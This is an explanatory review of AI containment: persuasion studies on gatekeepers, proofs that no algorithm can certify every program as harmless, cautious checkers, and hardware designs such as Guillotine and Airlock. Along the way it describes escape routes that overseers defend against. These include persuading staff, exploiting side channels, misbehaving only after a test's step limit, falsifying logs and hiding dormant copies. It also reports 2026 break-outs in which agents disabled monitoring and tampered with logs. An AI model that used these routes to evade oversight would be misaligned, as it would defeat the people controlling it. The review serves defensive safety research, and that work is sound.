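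Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these studies, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a conversation. The set-up most optimised for persuasion shifted ratings by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

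A chatbot may also change people's views just because they have spent time thinking about the topic. Walter (2026) designed two experiments on political polarization that can help separate this effect from the chatbot's persuasion. Both test a chatbot that tries to reduce polarization. One compares it with a neutral chatbot, and the other with human persuaders and a fixed text. The comparison with a fixed text is useful for assessing an Oracle because it helps show how much the danger depends on letting the AI reply.

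The three 2025 studies used models now well behind the best, so their results may understate what current systems can do. They show that models can match or beat ordinary people at persuasion in a short conversation, and in the quiz this included misleading people who had money at stake.

### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

A survey participant who moves from 40 to 56 on a scale of agreement gives up nothing, need not tell anyone and can move back the next day, whereas a gatekeeper who releases an AI breaks a known rule and may be unable to undo it. The gatekeeper would also have been trained to expect attempts at persuasion, while a survey participant has no particular reason to resist them.

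The quiz comes closer, because people acted on what they heard and lost money when it was wrong. But nobody had forbidden them to follow their partner's advice. Half the time the advice was good, so it made sense to consider it.

Average effects are also a poor guide to rare and extreme decisions. A shift of 16 points could come from nearly everyone moving a little or from a few people changing their minds completely. For an AI to get out, only one person with the necessary authority has to give in once. The AI may have months to try to persuade several staff members, whereas the experiments gave each participant one or a few short conversations. If a trained operator had a 0.1% chance of giving in each day, independently of other days, the chance of giving in at least once over 1,000 days would be about 63%.

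A closer test would put trained staff in charge of a realistic system, with a clear rule and a penalty for breaking it, and let a model spend several weeks trying to persuade them to break it. The researchers would have to publish the number of attempts as well as the successes. The staff would still know or suspect that nothing terrible would happen if they gave in.

### Two keys instead of one

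Yudkowsky's rules leave the whole decision to one person, but an organisation does not have to. In July 2002, Sandberg (2002) suggested on the mailing list that the game be played with a committee of gatekeepers. Yudkowsky's page lists several such versions as ideas for future tests, including one in which the AI must convince a majority.

Players on a forum for the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase* discussed the same weakness. One compared the gatekeeper to a prison, where many prisoners presumably argue for their release but few get out that way, because they would have to convince a system of people who check one another. In *The AI Box Experiment*, Byzantine Laser proposed giving control of the computers and their outside links to people who have little or no contact with the AI. Another player noted that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time without having keys to the cells.

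The benefit of a second key depends on whether the two people would give in for the same reasons. Suppose each has a 10% chance of giving in. If the chances are independent, both give in only 1% of the time. But suppose in 5% of cases the AI finds an argument that would work on anybody, and the rest of each person's 10% comes from individual weaknesses. Both then give in a little over 5% of the time, and a third or fourth key would barely help. It is therefore better for the second person to have different training, a different employer, and no contact with the AI, including through the first person, who may pass on the argument that worked.

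Limits on conversation also make persuasion harder. Operators can keep sessions short and rotate the staff who read the answers. They can also prevent anyone from deciding to release the AI during a conversation, with rules such as requiring a written request and a wait of several weeks. Yudkowsky's game doesn't allow a real delay, because when a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the person playing the AI can say that the week has already passed.

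These precautions do not deal with the answers the AI is allowed to give. One of the forum's players pointed out that people could free an AI by running a program it had written or following advice that seemed harmless. To guard against this, the second person would have to approve each use of the Oracle's answers and understand them well enough to know when to refuse.

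## A proof that no algorithm can always tell a harmful AI from a harmless one

An Oracle's answer may be a computer program, and whoever approves it needs to know what it will do when run. An automated checker would not get tired or be swayed by flattery, but *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can judge every program correctly. An algorithm that could would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

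The paper starts with a scenario in which people have perfectly confined a superintelligence and experts are testing it to decide whether to release it. The question is whether the experts can be sure of correctly judging if it is harmless. The paper reprints Bostrom's list of control methods, including boxing, but the proof does not depend on any of them.

### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero will halt, but a program that keeps adding one to a number, with no instruction to stop, will run forever. The halting problem is to write a single program that can tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt or run forever on that input.

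Running the program can show that it halts, but not that it will run forever, because a program still running after a year may halt a minute later.

Suppose somebody has nevertheless solved the problem with a program called Halt. Given a program P and an input I, Halt always returns "yes" if P halts on I and "no" if P runs forever. A programmer could then use Halt to write another program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program P and does the following:

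1. Use Halt to find out whether P halts when its input is its own code.
2. If the result is "yes", run forever.
3. If the result is "no", stop.

When Contrary runs on its own code, it runs forever if Halt returns "yes" and stops if Halt returns "no". Halt's answer is wrong in both cases, so a perfect Halt cannot exist.

Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable. Turing proved that no method can work for every program, but many individual cases can still be decided. For example, anyone can see that the countdown from ten will halt.

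### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output. R must also be able to simulate any other program. The definition does not require the machine to be clever. An ordinary laptop with an internet connection nearly meets it, and falls short mainly because its memory is limited.

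The "harming problem" is to write a function Harm(R, D) that always returns TRUE if running program R on input D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. The "containment problem" adds a second function, Control(R, D), which disables R if Harm returns TRUE and lets it run otherwise. The check must not itself hurt anyone, so Harm has to predict the consequences in isolation. Both problems assume that harm has already been defined precisely.

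To show that Harm cannot exist, they describe a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and any input I, and has two lines:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

Line 1 does no harm, because T only computes and has no contact with the outside world. The machine reaches line 2 only if line 1 finishes, which happens only if T halts on I. So if T halts, HaltHarm harms people, and if T runs forever, HaltHarm is harmless. In symbols:

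Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I.

A perfect Harm could therefore be used to decide whether any program T halts on any input I, by applying Harm to HaltHarm with T and I as its inputs, without running HaltHarm. Since no algorithm can decide this for every program and input, a perfect Harm is impossible.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. The program tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and does something forbidden if it finds an exception, so it is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture either. A perfect checker would therefore have to settle a famous open problem to classify a program of a few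 lines.

To apply this general theorem about programs to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine could simulate every program and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it.

### Recognising a superintelligence

The paper also argues that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. This argument relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no algorithm can always tell whether a program accepts exactly one password. The authors treat superintelligence as another such property.

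The physicist Matthew Fox disputed this in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend entirely on what a program outputs for each input, and intelligence probably depends on speed as well. Fox suggests that people would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to give each of the same answers. If so, Rice's theorem does not apply directly, and no one has proved whether an algorithm could recognise intelligence in every program.

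Fox raises a similar objection about containment, because a machine might leak a secret by writing it briefly in its memory without ever outputting it. But this objection relies on his own definition of containment, and it does not affect the theorem about harm, which has its own proof through HaltHarm.

Even if someone repaired the argument about intelligence, it would apply only to a judge who must classify every possible program. People can still discover that a particular chess program is stronger than they are by losing to it. A machine that hid its ability would be harder to recognise, but Rice's theorem has no bearing on how likely such deception is.

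### Particular programs and isolated machines

The main published objection is that nobody needs to judge every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Yampolskiy, who is much more sympathetic to the original paper's conclusion, noted that the paper proves containment unsolvable "only for arbitrary programs".

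Assuming that a superintelligence can run any program does not close this gap, because it does not have to run them all. CSER argues that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also work through any program, but that does not make people unpredictable in principle.

Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers" to show how hard particular cases can be. A busy beaver is a machine that writes more symbols before halting than any other halting machine of its size. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, the best five-state machine yet found ran for 47,176,870 steps, but nobody knew whether it was a busy beaver, because nobody had managed to analyze about 40 other machines. An online collaboration proved that it was in 2024, 35 years after its discovery. So people can settle a particular case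 of an undecidable problem, but doing so can take decades even for a machine far simpler than any AI.

The theorem also gives no reason to think that a physically isolated machine will get out. The proof assumes that isolation works, since line 1 of HaltHarm is harmless only because T cannot affect the outside world. An air gap prevents a program from sending an email whether or not any algorithm could have predicted that it would try. Real barriers may fail because of faulty equipment or careless staff, but those failures are unrelated to the halting problem.

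A monitor that watches a program as it runs can avoid the problem too. It could let HaltHarm run and block HarmHumans() if the program reached line 2, so it would not need to predict whether line 1 would finish. This works only if the monitor can detect the harmful step before the damage is done.

### A checker that refuses what it cannot verify

The function Harm must never approve a harmful program or refuse a harmless one. The theorem does not rule out a cautious checker that refuses every program it cannot verify. Such a checker never approves a harmful program, but it refuses some harmless ones.

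Take a simple language in which an instruction called HARM is the only way to do damage. Programs in this language have no input and cannot change their own code or load any other code. Here are three cautious checkers, each more permissive than the one before:

- **Checker A** approves a program only if HARM appears nowhere in its text.
- **Checker B** approves everything that A does. It also runs each remaining program for up to 1,000 steps, with HARM disabled, and approves it if it finishes without reaching HARM.
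- **Checker C** approves everything that B does. It also approves a program that returns to exactly the same state during those 1,000 steps without reaching HARM, because the program will then repeat itself forever.

| Program | Harmful? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 and 2, then stop | No | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| HARM, then stop | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| If 1 = 2, HARM; then stop | No | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
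| Repeat this line forever; then HARM | No | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture; if found, HARM | Unknown | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

None of the three checkers ever approves a harmful program, and each improvement lets through more harmless ones. The Goldbach program remains a problem because, unless it finds an exception to the conjecture, it never finishes or returns to an earlier state. If somebody proved the conjecture, programmers could add a rule to approve this program, but other harmless programs would still fail the check.

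Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that never approves a harmful program must also fail to approve some harmless one. For any such checker, he constructs a program that searches for evidence that would make the checker approve it, and does harm if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would find it and do harm, so the checker would have approved a harmful program. Since the checker never does that, no such evidence exists, and the program is harmless but can never be approved. He built such programs for four simple checkers, and each was less than 1,000 characters longer than its checker. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a related result: any fixed verifier that makes no false approvals will fail to certify compliant cases above some level of complexity.

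A crude checker may reject many safe systems. Pérez-Acle tested Checker A's rule on every machine in a family of very small ones. It approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. More refined methods did much better on a different set, all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. They determined whether a program was safe in 98.2% of cases and were never wrong. The machines and programs in these tests were tiny, so neither result shows how many useful AI systems a cautious checker would refuse.

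Engineers already use cautious checkers. One example Pérez-Acle gives is the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe, so it also rejects some safe ones.

The harder problem for AI is that there is no HARM instruction to look for. An Oracle could use the same "print" instruction to give a cooking recipe or directions for making a poison. A checker that treated every printed word as potentially harmful would reject any AI that communicates. A more selective checker would need a precise definition of which messages are harmful, and the theorem assumes that this definition already exists.

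### Finite memory and limited time

Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory. A program that uses *m* bits can be in at most 2ᵐ states. If it has no outside input and is still running after 2ᵐ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will never halt. Checker C would therefore always be right if it could run every program for long enough.

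For most programs that would take far too long. A program with only 300 bits of memory, enough for fewer than 40 characters of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle shows that any checker that is always right, whatever its method, must take on the order of 2ᵐ steps on some programs and needs roughly as much memory as the programs it judges. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point, that checking one computer would take a much bigger computer, which would need a still bigger one to check it.

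Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, adds that even if people could check one finite system, no algorithm can certify safety across all finite systems. He thinks this matters because an AI that rewrites itself becomes a different system, which the old certificate does not cover. That is a good reason not to let an AI rewrite itself unchecked, but operators who freeze a system and check each new version before running it need to judge only the versions they want to use.

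A time limit makes the question more manageable. To find out whether a program does harm within an hour, operators can run it in a sandbox for an hour with the harmful operation blocked. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. In the worst case, then, the best perfect test is to run the program in isolation. But the test is valid only if the program receives the same input as it would outside. If that input is the state of the world, nobody can supply it in full.

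### Small errors and proofs of safety

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible. In the best case, they write, people would have to live with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. A cautious checker can make all its errors by refusing harmless machines, so no harmful machine has to get through.

They also observe that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and are confident that their phones will not start a nuclear war, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. When Motherboard raised the possibility in 2016 of testing an AI's behaviour, Alfonseca replied that making sure a superintelligence "won't ever cause harm to humans" would not be feasible. This may well be right, but it is a judgment that goes beyond the theorem, and "won't ever"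 is a much higher standard than people apply to other dangerous technologies.

Pérez-Acle's simulations help show when approximate tests are useful. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, about 1.6% of which were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Most random programs that misbehave do so quickly. But anyone who knows the step limit can write a program that misbehaves only after the test ends, and a hostile AI might do the same. Longer tests therefore protect well against accidents but much less well against a capable adversary.

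Another answer is to build only systems whose safety people can prove. Melo and colleagues accept that no one can verify an arbitrary AI, but propose assembling AIs from parts with proven properties and ensuring that they always halt. A "judge" program can then examine each answer and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. The halting problem does not prevent this, because the judge examines one finite answer rather than everything the AI might do, but the problem can return if the answer is itself a program. They also warn that running a language model in a loop, as an agent does, removes the guarantee of halting unless the designers limit the number of steps. They say the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

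*Provably safe systems* (2023) goes further and proposes proof-carrying code, in which hardware runs an AI only if it comes with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys its requirements, such as never escaping. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is comparatively easy, so people could ask an untrusted AI to find one. Hasan also favours proofs for individual cases.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of answer. They wrote that formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that software behaves correctly, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. They argued that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not operate under such restrictions. Gumbau Mezquita similarly describes boxing and proof-carrying code as giving up some generality, speed or exactness in return for safety. These objections concern what would be given up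 for safety, and they do not show that a useful AI with a proof of safety is impossible, though any such proof would depend on how well harm was defined.

### The title and the theorem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm humans. Operators therefore cannot rely on a universal and infallible test when they decide what to release, which gives only limited support to the weak claim that isolation alone is not enough. The title suggests a stronger result, that any superintelligence will defeat any barrier, but the proof does not mention barriers. It also gives no probability that a particular AI will do harm, with or without isolation.

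*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, the 2016 preprint, headed its central section "Containment is incomputable". The published version moderated this to "Total Containment Is Incomputable" but kept the paper's title. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, made the broader claim to the public. Even so, it objected to walling an AI off from the internet on the grounds that this would make the AI less useful, not that the AI would get out.

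Much of the difference comes from the paper's definition of "containable", which requires a strategy that stops the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise". Keeping a superintelligence permanently switched off would prevent all the harm it could do, but would not meet this definition, because that would also prevent its harmless actions.

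## Two engineering designs for a container

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* starts with experts testing a perfectly confined machine and does not explain how to build the confinement. Two groups of computer scientists have tried to work that out. James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy set out requirements in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) and published guidelines a year later. In *Guillotine* (2025), Mickens, Radway and Netravali designed a special computer with kill switches and proposed a law requiring AI companies to use it. Both groups expected parts of any container to fail, and tried to arrange the rest so that one failure would not let the AI out.

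### Why testing an unknown AI may be unsafe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as a human at most mental tasks. Careful developers would test an AGI thoroughly before using it, but the 2016 paper warns that the test itself may be unsafe.

Babcock and colleagues relied on the theory of "basic AI drives", which holds that an AI with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources, because these help with most goals. Such an AI would have a motive to falsify its test results, hack other computers and hide dormant copies of itself in the laboratory's equipment. They thought that even if the theory is wrong, it may still serve as an upper bound on how hard the problem could be.

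Developers may also not know what they are testing. In one of the 2016 paper's examples, a program that plays *Super Mario Brothers* develops into an AGI. Its developers would have had no obvious reason to put the early versions in a container.

The container's designers agreed with Vinge that containment is not a long-term solution. They meant it as a laboratory for developing AIs that learn human values and that help their creators find and fix bugs, or at least do not resist. An AI with both properties would not need a container, but experience with software suggested that developers were very unlikely to build such an AI on the first try.

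### What a container has to guarantee

Babcock gave a talk on the subject, and the slides, MIRI's *The AGI Containment Problem*, list seven things a container should guarantee. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.)

- The system runs only the code the developers want, and only where they want it.
- It has no unexpected channels for input or output.
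- Log files and debugging information are accurate.
- Tripwires, the alarms that shut the system down, are reliable.
- Developers can repeat a run exactly.
- A reset really does remove everything the AI left behind.
- One test cannot affect another.

Only the first two are mainly meant to keep the AI in. The others are meant to keep the test results trustworthy. If an AI could have edited the log, passing a hundred tests is weak evidence of how it behaves.

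This is why the guidelines call for more than an air gap. Babcock and colleagues agreed that a laboratory can physically disconnect its computers from the internet, but said this does not protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware from tampering. The 2016 paper also warned that developers may make unintended connections.

According to the slides, an air gap removes a whole class of attack, but in practice all AGI experiments would run on networked computers "so developers can get work done", probably with routers that limit where messages can come from and go to. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* later expressed a similar reluctance, calling "airgap" an "underspecified term" that understates the compromises needed for AI services, which are inherently connected, and preferring "flexible network isolation".

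### Layers and alarms

Babcock and colleagues checked the security records of the main sandboxing products and found that each had a critical weakness discovered within the previous two years. The rate of discovery suggested that many more remained, so they recommended defence in depth, in which an AI would have to get through several overlapping barriers one by one, starting with the innermost.

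The barriers should also be of different kinds, because similar ones tend to share weaknesses. The guidelines list five kinds: physical isolation, programming languages that restrict what a program can do, limits enforced by the operating system, virtual machines, and emulators that imitate a processor one instruction at a time. Emulators greatly slow the computer down.

Layers protect much better if failed attempts set off an alarm. Suppose each attempt on a layer has a 1% chance of success, and the AI can try without limit. It will get through one layer after 100 attempts on average, and three after 300, which a fast machine may do quickly. Now suppose each failed attempt has a 50% chance of triggering a shutdown. The AI's chance of getting through one layer before a shutdown is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5), or about 2%. For three layers, it is about 1 in 129,000.

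That figure assumes that the layers fail independently and that the AI must learn by trial and error. An AI that could study a copy of the container's software might succeed on its first attempt, so the guidelines advise keeping such information from it. They argue that secrecy is more practical here than in ordinary computer security because researchers control everything the AI learns from. That assumption was reasonable in 2017, but it doesn't hold for a language model trained on much of the web, including manuals for the software that confines it.

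Babcock and colleagues distinguished technical tripwires, which react to events such as the AI changing its own code, from semantic tripwires, which react to the content of its thoughts, such as a plan to deceive its developers. They considered it too early to design semantic tripwires because nobody knew how an AGI would represent a plan. They also worried that developers might switch off a tripwire that gives too many false alarms, and that the AI might use an alarm's report to influence whoever reads it, so the alarm might need to withhold details of what happened.

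### Light, medium and heavy containment

Few people will use a container that makes research much slower or harder, so the guidelines sort containment by what developers would tolerate.

Light containment, which includes firewalls and software sandboxes, has to be simple and convenient. It suits teams that do not think they are close to an AGI and only need to keep a system from escaping before they notice a breakthrough. Medium containment is for teams that know they may be testing a human-level system. It can use special hardware and outside supervision, but costs must stay within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment is for cases that require strong theoretical grounds for security. It includes Yampolskiy's yes-or-no answers and running the AI on encrypted data.

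Babcock and colleagues expected competition to make heavy containment impractical, because any team that used it would fall behind. They also feared that researchers would break something essential to a container's security once the container got in the way of their work. To prevent this, they wanted the container's builders to work with AI researchers and test it with the tools those researchers already use.

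This was hard because large AI systems run on many linked machines, whereas most sandboxes are designed for one. The AI systems also need graphics processors (GPUs), whose drivers are very large and require deep access to the hardware. Babcock's slides quote a former Nvidia developer who put one part of such a driver at one to two million lines of code. The guidelines proposed building a prototype from existing tools but did not present one.

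Developers adopted several of the recommendations after the break-outs of 2026. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments, defence in depth and the use of its strongest models to attack its own containment. The company also reduced standing access rights and worked on better security logs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, a method close to a semantic tripwire. These measures are all light or medium containment, and OpenAI may not have taken any of them from the two papers, since most are standard security practice.

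### Why Guillotine replaces the ordinary hypervisor

A hypervisor is a program that lets one physical computer run several virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own operating system and behaves like a separate computer, but the hypervisor controls which memory and devices each virtual machine can use. Cloud companies use hypervisors to rent one physical computer to many customers.

Mickens and colleagues, who presented Guillotine at a 2025 workshop on operating systems, thought an ordinary hypervisor was unsuitable for a dangerous AI. It runs on the same processor cores as the programs it controls, so it leaves traces of its activity in shared hardware. These traces create side channels, or indirect information leaks, that a malicious AI might use to learn how its container works. An ordinary hypervisor is also complicated, because it must serve many kinds of software and divide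 the machine fairly among them. Later tests support the general worry. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted one tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine "is not enough" for a cyber-capable agent (Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*).

Guillotine therefore gives the AI and its supervisor separate processor cores and separate memory. No wire connects the AI's cores to the supervisor's memory. The supervisor's cores can pause the AI, read and change its memory, erase hidden traces or cut its power. They also lock the AI's memory so that the AI cannot add new program code after starting, which is meant to prevent it from improving itself.

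The AI can reach the outside world only through channels called ports. Suppose it wants to look something up in a database:

1. It writes the request into a small area of shared memory and alerts the supervisor.
2. The supervisor examines the request.
3. If the request seems reasonable, the supervisor contacts the database itself.
4. It puts the result in the shared memory and alerts the AI.

The supervisor can log every exchange. Access to the GPUs works the same way. Because GPUs do most of a large model's calculations, the delay could determine whether anyone would want to use the design, but Mickens and colleagues don't estimate it.

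The supervisor's software is small, partly so that mathematicians and programmers can prove it free of certain errors. If the software still fails an internal check, the machine shuts down. The supervisor also identifies itself to any computer it contacts, to warn that a dangerous AI may be using the connection. It refuses connections from other Guillotine machines so that their AIs cannot improve one another.

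The design leaves open how to recognise misbehaviour. Guillotine passes its observations to a detector and acts on the result, but Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a "black box" and only sketch how it might work. If the detector misses a harmful answer, separate processor cores will not help. The design also covers only models that have finished training. The OpenAI break-out began in a test environment, and an agent under test often writes and runs its own programs. On a Guillotine machine, the agent would presumably have to run them on another computer, which would need a container too.

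### Kill switches and the nuclear comparison

Guillotine has six levels of isolation, from normal supervised use to the destruction of the equipment.

| Level | What happens | What reversing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The AI uses its ports under supervision | – |
| Probation | Tighter limits on ports, more logging, or both | Lifting the limits |
| Severed | All ports closed; cores stay on for inspection | Reopening the ports |
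| Offline | Power off, cables disconnected | Reconnecting them |
| Decapitation | Cables physically damaged | Replacing them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys everything | Building a new facility |

Seven administrators share control. It takes five votes to move to a less restrictive level and three to move to a stricter one. An AI that had won over four administrators could therefore neither free itself nor stop the other three from shutting it down. With five it could do both, so an argument that works on almost everyone would defeat this system, just as it would defeat a second key. The software can tighten the restrictions by itself but can never loosen them. The supervisor and the control console also exchange regular signals, and the machine goes offline if these stop.

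Mickens and colleagues compare the physical measures with the fail-safes of nuclear power plants. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard research centre that Mickens directs, extends the comparison to a plant's containment structure and calls Guillotine "air-gapped". That term is misleading, because the AI can normally send and receive messages through its ports, and the cables are disconnected only at the fourth level.

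The comparison is useful because nuclear engineers also plan for the failure of their first line of defence. But a failing reactor shows measurable signs, such as heat and pressure, while there is no agreed measure of an AI's intentions. Flooding the building can also help only if somebody notices the break-out before the AI has fully escaped.

Fail-safes could also do a lot of damage if triggered by mistake. Under the voting rule as written, three mistaken administrators could destroy a data centre. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) object that even switching off a whole chip is too drastic for many threats, interrupts harmless work and creates a single point of failure. They propose slowing a suspicious AI by restricting the chip's memory system. In their simulations, cutting one resource to an eighth reduced performance by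 up to 80%. A slowed AI can still do harm, but an operator would probably be more willing to slow a system on weak evidence than to destroy it.

### The law that Guillotine needs

Guillotine can only protect people if AI companies use it, so Mickens and colleagues include regulation, which they call the "policy hypervisor", as the last part of the design. They want laws to specify how such machines are built and to require them for models that pose systemic risks, a category from the European Union's AI Act. Regulators could check remotely that a model runs on approved hardware. They would also inspect the buildings in person, as inspectors do under nuclear weapons treaties, to look for tampering, unauthorised hardware and badly maintained kill switches.

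Schneier (2025) recommended the paper in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, noting that many proposed AI safety policies lack a robust means of technical enforcement. Guillotine would supply one, but nobody would have to install it without a law requiring it.

Both designs accept the weak claim that no single barrier is enough, and Guillotine's legal measures also address critics' concerns beyond technical break-out. Voting makes it harder for an AI to persuade its overseers. A legal duty could stop an owner from connecting a dangerous system for convenience, and would bind other developers in the same jurisdiction. Preventing harm from permitted outputs still depends on the detector, whose design is unspecified.

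### What engineers have built so far

Guillotine was only a design in 2025, and the paper reports no prototype or tests. SentinelOne's *A Sober Analysis of AI Impact* (October 2026), an account of a talk by Mickens, still calls it a "hypervisor design". Mickens invited others to work on it and expected hardware isolation to be an important research direction over the next five years.

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) built a related system, described in *Airlock*, that puts an agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines. It uses protections in recent Arm processors to isolate each from the other and from the host computer. The supervisor checks every file and network request against rules the user has set, and keeps the log. This is meant to work even if the agent has taken full control of its own virtual machine. Abdollahi and colleagues were responding partly to audits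 of recent incidents, which found that some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs, as Babcock and colleagues had feared.

On a development board that approximates the intended hardware, Airlock slowed file operations and short messages by less than 15%. It cut network capacity by half or more, which, according to the paper, matters little for typical agent tasks. This loss of performance is at the level the 2017 guidelines associate with medium containment. The figures measure speed and do not show how well the barrier would withstand an attack. Airlock also does not guarantee protection against physical attacks, hidden timing signals or misuse of services that the agent has permission to use.

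### Cost, complexity and people who get around the rules

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) says that containment is expensive because it requires duplicate models and more complicated infrastructure, and that organisations with weaker requirements accept less of it. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays". Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would cost more to run, and suggest a "safe harbour" rule that reduces a company's legal liability for harm caused by its AI if the company followed best practice. The incentive works only if the liability is large. A company expecting to pay $10 million a year in damages has no financial reason to spend $50 million on avoiding them.

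Adding layers also creates more opportunities for mistakes. In *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018) reviewed the work of Babcock and colleagues and warned that separately designed barriers can leave unprotected zones between them. They argued from general experience in software engineering and did not test a container, but the warning applies to any prototype assembled from existing tools. Guillotine reduces this risk because its hardware and software are designed together and it omits features that ordinary hypervisors need, but it would require manufacturing new chips.

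People are also tempted to let AI run a complex container. In the comments on Schneier's post, a reader named Jesse Thompson predicted that people would probably let the AI run its own cage and tripwires "out of sheer laziness". By August 2026 OpenAI expected models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that safeguards would improve along with the systems they guard. But if the AI guarding the container and the AI inside it are versions of the same model, they may share blind spots or even aims, and the layers of defense are no longer independent. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* describes the principle of developing and training the checking AI separately from the AI it checks, which would help.

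The guidelines warn that researchers would break inconvenient safeguards, and the behavior of ordinary users gives this some support. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that sandboxes for AI agents have become popular products, but that anecdotally most people who use AI coding agents do not run one. These users face much smaller risks than a laboratory testing an AGI, and nobody inspects their computers. A laboratory could require containment and check for it, but its researchers would also be under more pressure to finish and would know the containment system well enough to get around it.

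## The argument that a sealed AI is useless and a useful one is not sealed

Researchers have a reason to get around a container whenever it stops them from using the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think this conflict between containment and usefulness has no solution. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers will not seal their AIs, and that sealing them would not work anyway.

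### The dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can stop an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and keeping everybody away. But then nobody could use the AI to cure cancer. If its owners instead ask it to invent a new technology, they give it a great deal of influence, because they intend to build what it describes.

Suppose the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, who has to build the technology from its instructions. She will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, so in effect the AI acts through her. Even if she is immune to persuasion, she can still do what the AI wants, because her job is to follow its instructions. In the AI-box game, by contrast, the AI has to persuade someone to break a rule.

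The argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI that cannot affect the world is safe but useless.
2. Its builders want it to do things that no human can do, such as inventing new technology.
3. To get those benefits, people must act on outputs that they do not fully understand.
4. People cannot check such outputs for hidden effects, and an AI with bad aims has a motive to include some.

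**Conclusion:** No way of sealing an AI with bad aims makes it both safe and useful.

Chalmers had already called a perfectly leakproof AI pointless, for much the same reason given in premise 1. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize premise 4 more. They compare checking a superintelligence's invention to checking a machine from an advanced alien race that badly wants to trick us.

### Where the argument depends on checking

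Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, but it describes only one end of a range. Babcock and colleagues wanted to use a container as a laboratory, and an AI that never invents anything is still of some use to researchers who study it.

Premise 2 fits superintelligence better than it fits present models. Today people often want an AI to do work they could do themselves with more time, such as translating a contract or finding a mistake in a program. Somebody with the right skills can check that work.

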